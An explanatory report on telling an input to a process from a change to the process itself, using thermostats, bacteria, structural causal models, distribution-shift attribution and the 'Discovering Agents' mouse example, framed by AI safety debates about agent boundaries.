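# Input to a process versus modification of the process

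## The distinction and the question behind it

An outside influence may give a system something to work on, or it may change how the system works. A cell breaks down glucose with enzymes it already has, whereas a mutagen (a chemical or form of radiation that alters DNA) changes the instructions from which the cell makes its enzymes. A flash of light gives the visual system a signal to process, while a brain lesion (an area of damaged tissue) removes some of what does the processing. The same distinction applies to language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A prompt gives the model text to respond to, while a weight edit changes some of the stored numbers that determine how the model responds to any prompt.

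Researchers in several fields rely on the distinction between input to a process and modification of it, mostly under their own names for it. Statisticians who study cause and effect separate an intervention that holds a variable at a fixed value from one that gives the variable a new rule for responding to its causes. Computer scientists distinguish data from program, and control engineers distinguish signals from parameters. Biologists, philosophers of mind and people who build neural networks have their own versions too. These versions do not always agree about a particular case, but that matters little until someone needs to apply the distinction. In AI safety, the hope is to use it to tell an agent's inputs from tampering with the agent, without having to ask what the agent wants.

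### The terms, shown on a thermostat

In this report, a process is anything that turns inputs and a current state into outputs and a next state. Cells, brains, programs and neural networks are all processes. A simple example that illustrates every term is a thermostat that switches a heater on when the room is below 20 degrees Celsius and leaves it off otherwise.

The input is a value that reaches the process from outside and that its mechanism acts on, here the temperature at the sensor. The output is the heater being on or off. The mechanism is the rule that determines the output from the input. It compares the temperature with 20 and turns the heater on if the temperature is lower. The number 20 is a parameter, a quantity that fixes which rule the process follows and stays constant while the process runs. A thermostat set to 18 would follow a different rule of the same form.

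The state consists of the values inside a process that change as it runs. The thermostat just described has none worth mentioning, but most real ones do, because a heater that switched at exactly 20 degrees would flicker on and off. A common remedy is a gap. The heater comes on below 20, goes off above 21, and in between stays as it was, so the device has to retain one fact, whether the heater is currently on. In general terms:

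(output, next state) = F(input, state; θ)

where F is the mechanism and θ stands for its parameters.

The response function maps every possible input to its output. For the thermostat without a gap, the heater is on at every temperature below 20 degrees and off at 20 or above. With the gap, the heater in a room at 20.5 degrees will be on if the room has been warming up from 19 and off if it has been cooling down from 22. Somebody who looked only at the present temperature might conclude that the rule had changed, when only the temperature history was different. The response function of a process with a state therefore has to map whole sequences of inputs, beginning at a given starting state, to outputs.

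Suppose the thermostat without a gap is set to 20 degrees, the room is at 21, and the heater is off. Then the heater comes on. Somebody may have opened a window and let the room cool to 18. An electrician may have swapped two wires, so that the heater runs when the room is warm and stops when it is cold. Or somebody may have turned the dial from 20 to 22. All three events have the same effect on the heater at that moment, but they differ in what the heater would do at other temperatures.

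| Temperature at the sensor | Window opened | Wires swapped | Dial turned to 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 degrees | on | off | on |
| 21 degrees | off | on | on |
| 23 degrees | off | on | off |

Opening the window changes the thermostat's input but not its response function, so it still gives the same output at each temperature. Swapping the wires changes the mechanism and reverses the output at every temperature. A single output therefore seldom reveals which kind of change has occurred. An observer needs to see either several outputs at different inputs or the wiring itself.

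The dial is less clear-cut. The device takes two inputs, a temperature T and a dial setting d, and turns the heater on if T is less than d. Call its response function G(T, d). Turning the dial changes the input d but leaves G the same. The circuit behind the dial, however, takes only T as input and compares it with a threshold that the dial sets. Turning the dial from 20 to 22 changes the circuit's response function from g₂₀(T) to g₂₂(T), so for the circuit the turn is a parameter change. Both descriptions are correct, since G(T, d) and g_d(T) are equal for every T and d. Anyone classifying the turn therefore has to say first where the process begins and ends.

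### A virus and a nutrient

The distinction matters little for a thermostat, but it matters more in the theory of agent boundaries, a small branch of AI safety research that grew largely out of a series of posts by Andrew Critch in 2022. An agent here is a system that takes in information and acts on its surroundings, and its boundary or membrane is whatever separates its inside from the rest of the world. (Critch and others have proposed formal definitions, most of them in terms of the causal links across it.) In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, Chris Lakin (2024) suggested that much of what people mean by an agent's safety may come down to keeping its membrane intact. His examples are a bacterium with its cell membrane, a nation with its borders, and a human mind that filters incoming information. He offered this as bare minimum safety, because an agent with an intact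 membrane stays alive and keeps control over its own interior, but the world outside may still go badly for it.

The proposal needs an account of what counts as "piercing" a membrane. A commenter under the post asked about this and listed seven cases, including distracting somebody by speaking, giving somebody free food that they would have bought anyway, and showing somebody an advertisement. A reply, apparently by davidad (the online name of the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple), addressed each case. According to the reply, speech probably does not pierce the membrane, because it arrives through the senses as usual, but a sound that causes damage does. Free food probably does not either, as long as it falls within normal operating conditions and the person has the usual control over whether to accept it.

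A commenter then asked about a case that these answers do not obviously cover, which is whether a virus that infects a cell violates the cell's boundary. The commenter pointed out that viruses generally do not break through the cell membrane, and that cells "let in" some of them. Some viruses do inject their DNA through the wall of a bacterium, but the description is fair for many viruses of animals, which use parts of the cell to get in. The Smart Set's *The Most Resilient Parasite*, a popular essay by a clinician, describes how proteins on the outside of a virus dock to receptors on the host cell; in influenza, one of these proteins binds to a sugar on the cell's surface.

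The commenter's second question was whether taking in nutrients also violates a cell's boundary. Presumably it does not, but nutrients too come from outside and enter with the help of the cell's own equipment. The commenter could not say what made the two cases different, "at least as long as we're not allowed to refer to preferences". Nobody in the thread answered directly.

Even if how they enter a cell does not distinguish a virus from glucose, what happens afterwards might. *The Virus Microenvironment* (Stanton, 2023), a short review for general readers, describes an infected cell as devoted to making viruses until it has used up its energy, when the virus spreads to neighbouring cells. By contrast, a cell burns or stores glucose and carries on much as before.

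### Why leave preferences out

If preferences were allowed, the puzzle would be easy to answer. The cell is better off with the nutrient and worse off with the virus, and if a cell can be said to want anything, it wants the nutrient. The commenter ruled that answer out because Lakin had presented independence from preferences as one of the idea's attractions. He quoted Critch, who aims to "treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences". Somebody might want this for at least three reasons.

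An agent's preferences may be unknown. Lakin gives the example of a bacterium, whose boundary one can respect by leaving its membrane undisturbed, without working out what it would like. People can be asked, but their answers are not always a safe guide. Another participant in the discussion under Lakin's post pointed out that someone who lets others declare their own boundaries "can get mugged too easily", since a person may claim almost anything as an intrusion. A test based on an agent's structure would not depend on the agent's testimony.

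Preferences are also contested, especially when they belong to a group. One commenter argued this about coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Any such scheme needs a rule for combining many people's wishes into one set. Different rules give quite different results, and the commenter saw nothing in the facts that would make one rule correct. A person could then find that the group's supposed preferences include harming that person. Protecting each person's boundary would not require solving this aggregation problem first, although the same commenter doubted that a boundary would hold against a very capable AI set on doing harm.

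The remaining reason, which bears most directly on the distinction between input and modification, is that an influence may alter the preferences themselves. If an intrusion is something the agent does not want, then a drug that creates a craving for itself stops counting as one once it has worked, and so does propaganda that wins over its audience. Going by the agent's earlier preferences instead would make ordinary education start to look like an intrusion, since it also changes what people want. The reply apparently by davidad had a related difficulty with advertising. It classed an advertisement as harmless if typical human interaction already includes effects of that kind, but admitted that existing advertising is "already pretty bad" and called this a weak point of the boundaries concept.

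Leaving preferences out also causes problems. A later dialogue, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024), discusses a patient who agrees to have a surgeon cut out a tumour. The knife goes through the skin whether or not the patient has agreed, so a machine that protected skin and ignored consent would stop the operation. Davidad used the example to explain what Critch's idea of boundary protocols would add, which is a way for people to permit a crossing. He thought that this idea, if it worked out, would be better than his own current version of boundaries, but he did not yet see how to fill in the mathematics. In a comment under the dialogue, Evan Miyazono asked how much of a toxin one may feed somebody before it counts as a violation, giving the examples of the carbon dioxide in one's breath, a little ethanol, and a lot of ethanol. He counted this among the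 cases where preferences are relevant. He found it hard to come up with a single convincing rule, though he added that this probably had more to do with his own limits than with the problem.

Nor can harm simply replace preference as the criterion for intrusion. The post *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* contrasts injecting harmless saline into another person's arm with injecting a deadly poison. Both violate the boundary, but only the poison destroys it. An unwelcome crossing may therefore do no damage, while a patient may welcome the surgeon's knife even though it cuts. Anyone proposing a criterion for intrusion has to specify whether it tracks preference or harm.

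### The candidate answer

The distinction between input and modification suggests an answer to the commenter that mentions neither preference nor harm. In the notation used for the thermostat, an influence is intake if it supplies a new input to F, and perhaps through F a new state, while leaving F and θ unchanged. It is an intrusion if it changes F or θ by some route other than the agent's own working. On this account, glucose is intake because the cell processes it by its existing rules, and the virus is an intrusion because it changes those rules.

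The test is appealing because it requires a description of how the agent works but not of what it likes, so it could apply in the same form to a bacterium, a person and a piece of software. It also takes account of the agent's inside, which may be an advantage over proposals that consider only the surface. One participant in the discussion under Lakin's post conjectured that most conditions on a membrane that ignore its contents will fail, because they are either so loose that an adversary can still damage the inside or so strict that they do damage themselves. But the participant defined damage as movement towards states that the agent disprefers, so judging the test by this standard still depends on the agent's preferences, even though the test itself does not.

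Another participant in that discussion, writing about AI systems rather than people, described a design close to the candidate answer. The neural network's weights stay frozen while it is in use, and after each task the software erases all intermediate values and returns to its starting state. A fixed specification lists what information may enter, and a further check rejects inputs unlike those in the training data. The participant reasoned that nothing can damage an isolated system that cannot change. In such a system, every outside influence is an input by construction. But the participant did not treat a fixed mechanism as sufficient protection, and said that leaving out any one of these measures, including the specification and the check, would make the scheme fail.

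The other person in that exchange replied that the membrane at issue was a human being's. This seriously complicates the candidate answer, because nobody can hold fixed how a human being responds. People learn, and cells switch genes on and off in response to what they absorb, so some change in how they respond is part of their normal working. The clause "by some route other than the agent's own working" is meant to allow for this, and the answer depends heavily on it. A simple virus has no ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, and has to use the cell's. Viral genes could therefore pass for one more input that the cell processes by its existing rules, which would put the virus in the same category as the glucose.

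The dial raises a similar problem. Turning it counts as intake if the boundary is drawn around the whole thermostat, but as an intrusion if the boundary is drawn around the circuit inside. For an agent, the membrane might settle where to draw the boundary, but the candidate answer then depends on someone having already located the membrane without consulting what the agent wants.

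## Causal models: setting a value and replacing an equation

The candidate answer counts an influence as intake if it supplies an input and leaves the mechanism unchanged. Applying it requires a precise account of what a mechanism is and what it takes to change one. Causal modelling, which represents causes mathematically to predict the effects of acting on them, provides such an account with structural causal models. A structural causal model consists of one equation for each variable, which gives that variable's value in terms of its direct causes. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, count structural equation models among the field's three major frameworks.

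The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the structural causal model in the 1990s from older work in genetics, economics and statistics. Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics* that its equations, unlike those of ordinary algebra, have a direction, with the quantities on the right determining the one on the left. If a disease of severity x produces a symptom of severity y, one might write y = βx + u, where u stands for everything else that affects the symptom. The rules of algebra also allow x = (y − u)/β, which could suggest that the symptom influences the disease. The structural equation makes only the symptom depend on the disease, so relieving the symptom directly would leave the disease unchanged.

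A model of the thermostat and its room needs three variables: W for whether the window is open, T for the temperature at the sensor, and H for whether the heater is on. For the first few minutes, before the heater has had time to warm the room, the equations are:

W = u_W

T = f_T(W, u_T)

H = f_H(T)

The function f_H is the thermostat's rule. The terms u_W and u_T stand for background factors that the model does not explain, such as the habits of the people in the room and the weather outdoors. Pearl calls these factors exogenous and the variables the model explains endogenous. Each function is the mechanism for one variable, so T is both the output of one mechanism and the input to the next.

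### Changing an input, fixing a value and changing a rule

Opening the window changes an outside input, W, and leaves every function in the model as it was.

Suppose somebody holds an ice pack against the sensor, so that it reads 18 degrees whatever the temperature of the room. To represent this, the modeller replaces the equation for T with T = 18 and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This is called a hard intervention, or surgery, and Pearl writes it as do(T = 18). The window no longer affects the sensor, but the thermostat responds to 18 degrees as it always did.

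The effect on the probabilities is easy to write down, as long as the background factors are independent of one another. Before the intervention, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(w, t, h) = P(w) P(t | w) P(h | t)

The intervention removes the factor for T and sets t to 18 in what remains:

P(w, h | do(T = 18)) = P(w) P(h | T = 18)

The probability that the window is open stays at P(w). Merely observing a reading of 18 degrees would raise that probability, because a low reading is evidence that somebody has opened the window.

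Swapping the wires is a soft intervention because it replaces the equation for H with another that still depends on T. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) uses the term "conditional intervention" when the new equation is a deterministic function of observable variables. A hard intervention is the limiting case, in which the new function is a constant.

In the formalism, fixing a variable's value replaces an equation, just as changing a rule does. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, describes fixing a variable as lifting it from "the influence of the old functional mechanism" and putting it under a new mechanism that sets the value. The ice pack therefore changes the mechanism that connects the room to the sensor. It leaves f_H unchanged, so for the thermostat it is a cold input. If an electrician instead bridges the switch so that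 the heater stays on, the intervention do(H = on) replaces f_H, the thermostat's own rule.

Whether setting a value counts as an input depends on which equation it replaces. A flash of light and an electrode might make the same neuron in the visual system fire. The flash works through the neuron's usual causes, while the electrode fixes the neuron's activity regardless of them. In a model that includes the neuron, the electrode replaces the neuron's equation, even if it alters no tissue and the effect ends when the current stops.

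Shachter and Heckerman, in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, treat both a variable and the rule that connects it to its causes as things a person could set. They note that the two interventions are the same when the variable has no causes in the model. This applies to W in the thermostat model, where opening the window and replacing W = u_W with W = open have the same effect on everything else.

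For a variable that has causes, fixing the value and changing the rule can have very different results. One of Shachter and Heckerman's examples concerns income, income tax and what is left to spend. A person who learns that they will pay no tax this year has probably lost their job, but a person who can choose to pay no tax keeps their income and is better off. Choosing to pay no tax is a hard intervention on the tax. Setting the tax rate is a soft intervention, because the amount still depends on income. Another example is a company that orders stock after seeing a forecast of demand. Forcing the forecast to read "highest demand" is worth nothing to the company, because the forecast then carries no information about real demand. Changing the rule so that the forecast follows demand more closely should be worth something.

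### The same total from two different changes

An observer can seldom tell from a single output which kind of change has occurred. Even a large number of outputs is not enough unless the observer also knows the corresponding inputs.

Suppose a laboratory keeps single bacteria in separate wells. X is 1 if a well contains sugar and 0 if not, and Y is 1 if the bacterium divides within the hour. Half of the wells contain sugar. A bacterium divides with probability 0.8 if it has sugar and 0.2 if it does not, so the overall probability of division is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

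One day the laboratory finds that the overall probability has risen to 0.74. Somebody may have put sugar in more of the wells, so that 90 per cent of them now have it:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Alternatively, the sugar may be as it was, while a mutagen has altered the bacteria so that they divide with probability 0.98 when they have sugar and 0.5 when they do not:

0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.74

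| | Wells with sugar | Division with sugar | Division without sugar | Division overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| More sugar | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| Altered bacteria | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.74 |

Counting only the total number of divisions cannot distinguish these cases, however many wells there are, but counting divisions separately in wells with and without sugar can. Out of 100 wells, the extra sugar would lead to about 72 divisions in the 90 wells that have it and 2 in the other 10. The altered bacteria would produce about 49 divisions in the 50 wells with sugar and 25 in the 50 without. Adding sugar leaves the conditional probabilities P(Y = 1 | X = 1) and P(Y = 1 | X = 0) unchanged, while altering the bacteria changes both.

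These conditional probabilities describe the effect of sugar only if nothing else influences both the sugar and the division. If the laboratory had given sugar mainly to the healthiest bacteria, the 0.8 would partly reflect their health. To rule this out, Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, requires the distribution of the response, given the treatment, to be the same whether somebody imposed the treatment or it came about in the ordinary course of events. Dawid adds that this condition will often be hard to justify.

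### Turning a changed mechanism into an input

In the table, extra sugar leaves the conditional probabilities unchanged, while the mutagen changes them. This seems to support the candidate answer, but a modeller can redescribe the mutagen as an input without changing any predictions.

To do so, the modeller adds a switch variable S, whose value determines which equation is in force. S is 0 without the mutagen and 1 with it. A single rule then covers everything. The probability of division is 0.8 or 0.2 when S is 0, depending on the sugar, and 0.98 or 0.5 when S is 1. This larger rule is the same before and after the laboratory adds the mutagen, and the only thing that changes is the value of S. The procedure works for any list of rules f₀, f₁, ..., f_k. The modeller defines

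G(x, s) = f_s(x)

and any change from one rule on the list to another becomes a change in s, with G held constant. The dial on the thermostat had the same ambiguity, which turns out to extend to any change of mechanism that somebody can list beforehand. Computability theory has a parallel result for programs, and the causal graphs that some researchers use to detect agents contain a similar variable for each rule.

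Pearl himself introduced interventions in this way. In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013), an older paper of his that reappeared under that date, each variable has an extra direct cause, which he writes F and which is called S here. The extra cause can be idle or can have the value do(x′), for any value x′ of the variable. With pa standing for the values of the variable's ordinary causes, the rule is:

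- if S is idle, the variable takes the value x with its usual probability P(x | pa)
- if S is do(x′), the variable takes the value x′ with probability 1 and any other value with probability 0.

Replacing an equation can be represented as setting a variable that looks like any other in an enlarged model. Pearl noted in his 1995 paper that modifying the original model transforms the probabilities in the same way as conditioning on a variable in the enlarged one.

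The list of rules can be very long. Shachter and Heckerman define a mapping variable whose values are all the possible functions from a variable's causes to the variable. With one binary cause and one binary effect, there are only four functions, namely "always 0", "always 1", "same as the cause" and "opposite of the cause". With ten binary causes, there are 1,024 combinations of inputs and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ functions. A mapping variable can in principle represent any change of rule between those causes and that effect, so having to list the changes beforehand is a weaker requirement than it sounds. The modeller still has to decide which variables the rule may depend on.

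The statistician Philip Dawid uses switch variables throughout his work and calls them regime indicators. For a treatment with two options, his indicator has three values: imposing the active treatment, imposing the control treatment, and leaving the choice to whatever usually determines it. According to *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023), Spirtes and colleagues had called them policy variables in 1993. Dawid gives the indicator no probability distribution because it represents a decision rather than a chance event. In *What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024), the treatment variable records which value occurred, and the indicator records how that value came about.

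This suggests a way to keep the distinction after the redescription, by marking some inputs as regime indicators and others as ordinary variables. Dawid and Pearl disagree about what supports the marking. Dawid adds an indicator only where an intervention would be meaningful and relevant to the problem, and he draws only those causal conclusions from an arrow that the indicators supply. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, objects that the modeller must already know the causal structure to attach the indicators correctly. In his example, X causes Y and an unobserved variable U affects both. Reversing all the arrows leaves the observable independencies unchanged but changes the consequences of attaching an indicator to X. Pearl says that he dropped the extra variables in the 1990s because they cluttered the graph with information it already contained. He prefers to ask which variables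 are sources of variation in which others, a question that also makes sense for the moon and the tides, where nobody can intervene.

Pearl's objection applies to the bacteria too. A graph with arrows from both the sugar and the mutagen to division does not show which is food and which is damage. A modeller who marks the mutagen as a regime indicator does so because of something they already know about mutagens.

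### An unmeasured input that looks like a changed mechanism

The opposite redescription is also possible. Suppose the laboratory finds that the probability of division has gone from 0.8 to 0.98 with sugar and from 0.2 to 0.5 without. By the test in the table, the bacteria have changed. But nobody has measured a second nutrient, N, which varies from well to well independently of the sugar. The bacteria follow a fixed rule:

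- if N is high, the bacterium divides with or without sugar
- if N is medium, it divides only with sugar
- if N is low, it does not divide.

At first N is high in 20 per cent of the wells, medium in 60 per cent and low in 20 per cent. A bacterium with sugar therefore divides with probability 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and one without sugar with probability 0.2. Later, a new supplier delivers a richer mixture, and the proportions become 50, 48 and 2 per cent. The probability of division rises to 0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98 with sugar and 0.5 without. These are the same probabilities that the mutagen produced, although here no bacterium's rule has changed.

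Dawid shows that, for any conditional distribution of Y given X, one can invent an error variable E and a deterministic function f such that Y = f(X, E) has that distribution. A change in the conditional distribution can then be represented by changing either f or the distribution of E. Many choices of f and E fit the same distribution, and Dawid stresses that observing the original variables cannot distinguish them, even with interventions.

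The laboratory could still measure N and sort the wells by both nutrients. If each group responded as before, it could conclude that the input had shifted. If the response had changed within the groups, it would have evidence of either a changed mechanism or an unmeasured third nutrient. Each additional measurement rules out some of these alternatives, but the laboratory cannot tell from the data when its list of inputs is complete.

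It is also impossible to observe a single bacterium's whole response function, which gives its output both with and without sugar, because in any given hour the bacterium either has sugar or does not. Under the fixed rule and the original proportions, 80 per cent of bacteria would divide with sugar, and three quarters of those would not have divided without it. But the same division rates, 0.8 with sugar and 0.2 without, would also occur in a population where 80 per cent divide only with sugar and the other 20 per cent divide only without it. Every bacterium that divided with sugar would then have needed it. The population rates alone therefore show only that between 75 and 100 per cent of the bacteria that divided with sugar needed it. Dawid discusses this problem in lawsuits where a person claims that a drug caused their illness. The available data usually give only a range for the probability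 that it did.

### Modularity

Surgery also relies on the assumption that one can change each equation without changing the others, which is known as modularity or autonomy. Replacing the equation for T with T = 18 gives the right prediction for the heater only if the ice pack does not also alter f_H, for instance by cracking the circuit board. Pearl builds modularity into the definition of a structural model, in which each function stays the same when the others change form.

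Real interventions often fail to be this clean. Shachter and Heckerman mention a software upgrade that fixes bugs and introduces new ones, so that anyone who predicted the system's quality from the fixed bugs alone would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who gives patients a drug that does nothing, while the act of giving it has a placebo effect. The entry lists four conditions, due to James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, that an intervention on X must meet before it can test whether X causes Y:

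- it takes complete control of X
- it does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X
- nothing that causes it affects Y by such a route
- it leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from those on the path from X to Y.

All four conditions refer to causes, and the entry concludes that interventions cannot define causation in non-causal terms. Similarly, anyone who says that an influence reached an agent as an input, without altering the agent's mechanism, is already making a claim about which causal routes the influence took.

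The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that many causal systems are not modular even in principle. Her best-known example is a carburettor, the part of an older car engine that mixes fuel with air. The shape of a single chamber helps determine several relations, including how much the pumped fuel and the fuel from another tube each contribute to the mixture. Reshaping the chamber to change one of these relations therefore changes others as well. Cartwright regards this as ordinary good engineering, since giving every relation its own part would waste space and material.

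Daniel Hausman and James Woodward, who defend modularity, reply that it is part of what makes mechanisms distinct. If nobody could change one equation without changing another, even in principle, the two equations do not describe separate mechanisms, and a better model would represent the system differently. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why this is plausible. Suppose Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V. Substituting the equation for Y into the equation for Z gives Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. The rewritten pair of equations fits the same observations. But it predicts that fixing Y would not affect Z, while the original pair predicts that it would if c is not zero. The original equations are modular if they are correct, but the rewritten ones are not. Because d contains a, anything that changes how Y responds to X also changes the rewritten equation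 for Z.

The reply works well when a modular description exists and the problem is the choice of equations. It is less clear that it answers Cartwright's carburettor example. A modeller can treat the chamber as a single mechanism and its shape as a variable that influences several effects. This preserves modularity, but the modeller can then no longer expect a separately changeable mechanism for each relation that matters. Cells and brains are probably more like the carburettor than like a circuit board with one component per function. For such systems, a modeller may be able to say that an influence changed the mechanism, but not which single rule it changed.

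### Attributing a shift in data

People who maintain machine-learning systems regularly face the laboratory's problem. When a model trained on old data to predict Y from X starts to predict less well, they need to know what has changed. The usual terms are covariate shift for a change in P(X) and concept shift for a change in P(Y | X). Extra sugar causes a covariate shift, and the mutagen causes a concept shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) explains why the difference matters. After a covariate shift, reweighting the old data can often correct much of the problem, because the relation between X and Y still holds. After a concept shift, the relation the model learned is out of date, and neither reweighting nor the standard ways of adapting a model to new data can guarantee good predictions.

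These terms do not quite match the distinction between inputs and mechanisms. The richer mixture of the second nutrient counts as a concept shift because P(Y | X) changes, even though the bacteria respond as before. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) notes that most definitions treat any change in the joint distribution of X and Y as drift, and proposes classifying shifts by cause instead. The cause may be a change in the distribution of exogenous variables, in the functions that relate the variables, or in the structure of the causal graph. This scheme correctly puts the second nutrient and the mutagen in different classes, but for the reasons given above, somebody with data on X and Y alone could not apply it to this case.

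Several methods are designed to divide a shift among its sources automatically. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) describes one by Budhathoki and colleagues. It builds hybrid distributions that use the new mechanisms for some variables and the old ones for the rest, then measures how much of the shift each hybrid reproduces. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) explains how Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing a total fairly among contributors, turn these comparisons into a share for each mechanism. In this vocabulary, the distribution of a variable without causes also counts as a mechanism, called a marginal mechanism.

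The bacteria show how the calculation goes. Suppose that the laboratory both adds the sugar and uses the mutagen. The overall probability of division rises from 0.5 to

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.932

which is an increase of 0.432. Either change alone gives an increase of 0.24, and two such increases would add up to 0.48, which is too much. The reason is that extra sugar makes less difference to the altered bacteria, which often divide without it. If the sugar comes first, it contributes 0.24 and the mutagen a further 0.192. If the mutagen comes first, the numbers are the other way round. The Shapley value averages over both orders and assigns 0.216 to each. The shares add up correctly, though they depend on the choice to average over orders, and they do not mean that half of the additional divisions have sugar as their cause and half the mutagen.

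The calculation also takes the causal graph as given. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues have proposed a hypothesis, called sparse mechanism shift, that could help to find the graph. They expect only a few of the causal mechanisms to change when conditions change. In the laboratory, extra sugar changes P(X) but not P(Y | X). Somebody who wrongly supposed that division causes sugar would describe the same data by P(Y) and P(X | Y), both of which change. P(Y = 1) goes from 0.5 to 0.74. The probability that a dividing bacterium has sugar goes from 0.8 to about 0.97, and for a bacterium that does not divide it goes from 0.2 to about 0.69. The hypothesis is a reason to prefer the first description, in which less has changed. But it is a generalisation about how the world tends to behave, and a single event that altered several mechanisms together, like a reshaped carburettor chamber, would be an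 exception.

All of these methods compare the old and new responses to the same inputs, but some inputs may occur in only one of the data sets. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is then ill-defined. If every well in the new data contains sugar, there is no new value of P(Y = 1 | X = 0) to compare with 0.2. The paper introduces a replacement measure that remains well defined, proves an error bound that combines it with covariate shift, and gives an algorithm called DataShifts for estimating both from finite samples. Such an estimate can indicate how much worse a model's predictions are likely to be on the new data. The laboratory would still have to leave sugar out of some wells to find out how the bacteria now respond without it.

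## Agents facing one changed event or a changed rule

The methods for attributing a shift in data assume that when one mechanism changes, the others stay the same. Animals, people and firms often break this assumption. A shop that finds its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably change how it sets prices, so a change in the customers' rule leads to a change in the shop's. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of response to define an agent as a system that would change its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) if its actions affected the world differently.

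Learning was already a problem for the candidate answer. This definition makes the problem worse, because it implies that a system whose rule never responded to anything would not be an agent.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a simulated mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, which can go left or right. Because of ice, the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

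going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

A mouse that knows these odds goes right.

Suppose an experimenter reverses the rule for the cheese, so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse has enough episodes to learn this. Going left now succeeds with probability 0.70, so the mouse switches to the left and does as well as before. Suppose instead that the experimenter leaves the rule alone and moves the cheese to the left in a single episode, without the mouse knowing. The mouse goes right as usual and gets the cheese only if it slips, which happens with probability 0.25.

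It helps to compare this mouse with a clockwork one that always goes right.

| | Mouse that learns | Clockwork mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | right, 0.70 | right, 0.70 |
| Cheese on the left in one episode | right, 0.25 | right, 0.25 |
| Cheese rule reversed for good | left, 0.70 | right, 0.30 |

Only a lasting change in the rule makes the two mice behave differently. They behave identically under the usual rule, even when a single episode is odd.

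### Mechanism variables

The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice D, its final position X, and its success U. Kenton and colleagues give each of these one mechanism variable, marked with a tilde. D̃ is the mouse's decision rule, X̃ is the probability that it ends up where it meant to go, and Ũ is the probability that the cheese is on the right. Much like the switch variables described earlier, a mechanism variable fixes how an ordinary variable depends on its causes. Here, though, one mechanism variable may influence another. In the mouse's graph, arrows run from X̃ and Ũ to D̃ because the mouse's rule depends on the ice and the cheese.

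To find these arrows, an experimenter holds every variable but two at fixed values, varies one of the two and checks whether the other responds. If p is the probability of not slipping and q the probability that the cheese is on the right, going right is better when

(2p − 1)(2q − 1) > 0

and going left is better when the product is negative. Reversing the cheese rule therefore changes the mouse's choice, and so does ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. If the experimenter makes both changes together, the mouse goes right again.

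A further test separates the mouse's goal from the means to it. The experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for instance by handing it out at random. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to the ice, so its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The mouse's success has no further effects in the model, yet its rule still responds to the cheese probability. This response disappears only if the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up. The algorithm uses this pattern to label D as a decision and U as the utility, the quantity the decision serves.

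The algorithm identifies an agent by finding an objective that the agent's behaviour serves. This may make it possible to locate agents without asking them what they want, but the boundary would still depend on something very like a preference.

### Interventions before and after the agent settles on a policy

Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions by whether they come before or after the agent selects its policy. The agent knows about a pre-policy intervention and can adapt to it. A post-policy intervention happens without the agent's knowledge, so the agent follows its old policy even if that no longer makes sense. Reversing the cheese rule and letting the mouse learn is a pre-policy intervention, and moving the cheese once is a post-policy one.

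The same act can be an input to a process or a modification of it, depending on what the agent can learn. If the experimenter permanently reversed the cheese rule but erased the mouse's memory of the new episodes, the mouse would keep going right and succeed with probability 0.30, like the clockwork mouse.

Suppose the mouse returns to the squares many times and can adapt only by learning from earlier episodes. An intervention on a mechanism then applies to every episode, while an intervention on an ordinary variable applies to one episode after the mouse's learning has settled down. Measuring a mechanism means observing many episodes after that point (strictly, infinitely many). On this reading, time scale separates mechanism variables from ordinary ones.

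On this reading, an arrow between two mechanisms stands for ordinary events that the graph leaves out. Kenton and colleagues show this with a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses among several options and gets a reward each time. In a graph of two rounds, the reward mechanism in round one affects that round's reward, which affects the policy in round two. When they leave the round-one choice and reward out of the graph, a direct arrow runs from the reward mechanism to the later policy. They then merge the two rounds' mechanisms into one set. So when the mouse "responds to the cheese rule", it is responding to a series of ordinary inputs, the occasions on which it did or did not find cheese. The detailed graph shows the mouse learning from these inputs, while the long-run graph shows only a change in its rule.

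The candidate answer has a clause about changes that come "by some route other than the agent's own working", and mechanised graphs give it a more exact meaning. In the graph, the mouse's rule has an equation of its own:

D̃ = g(X̃, Ũ)

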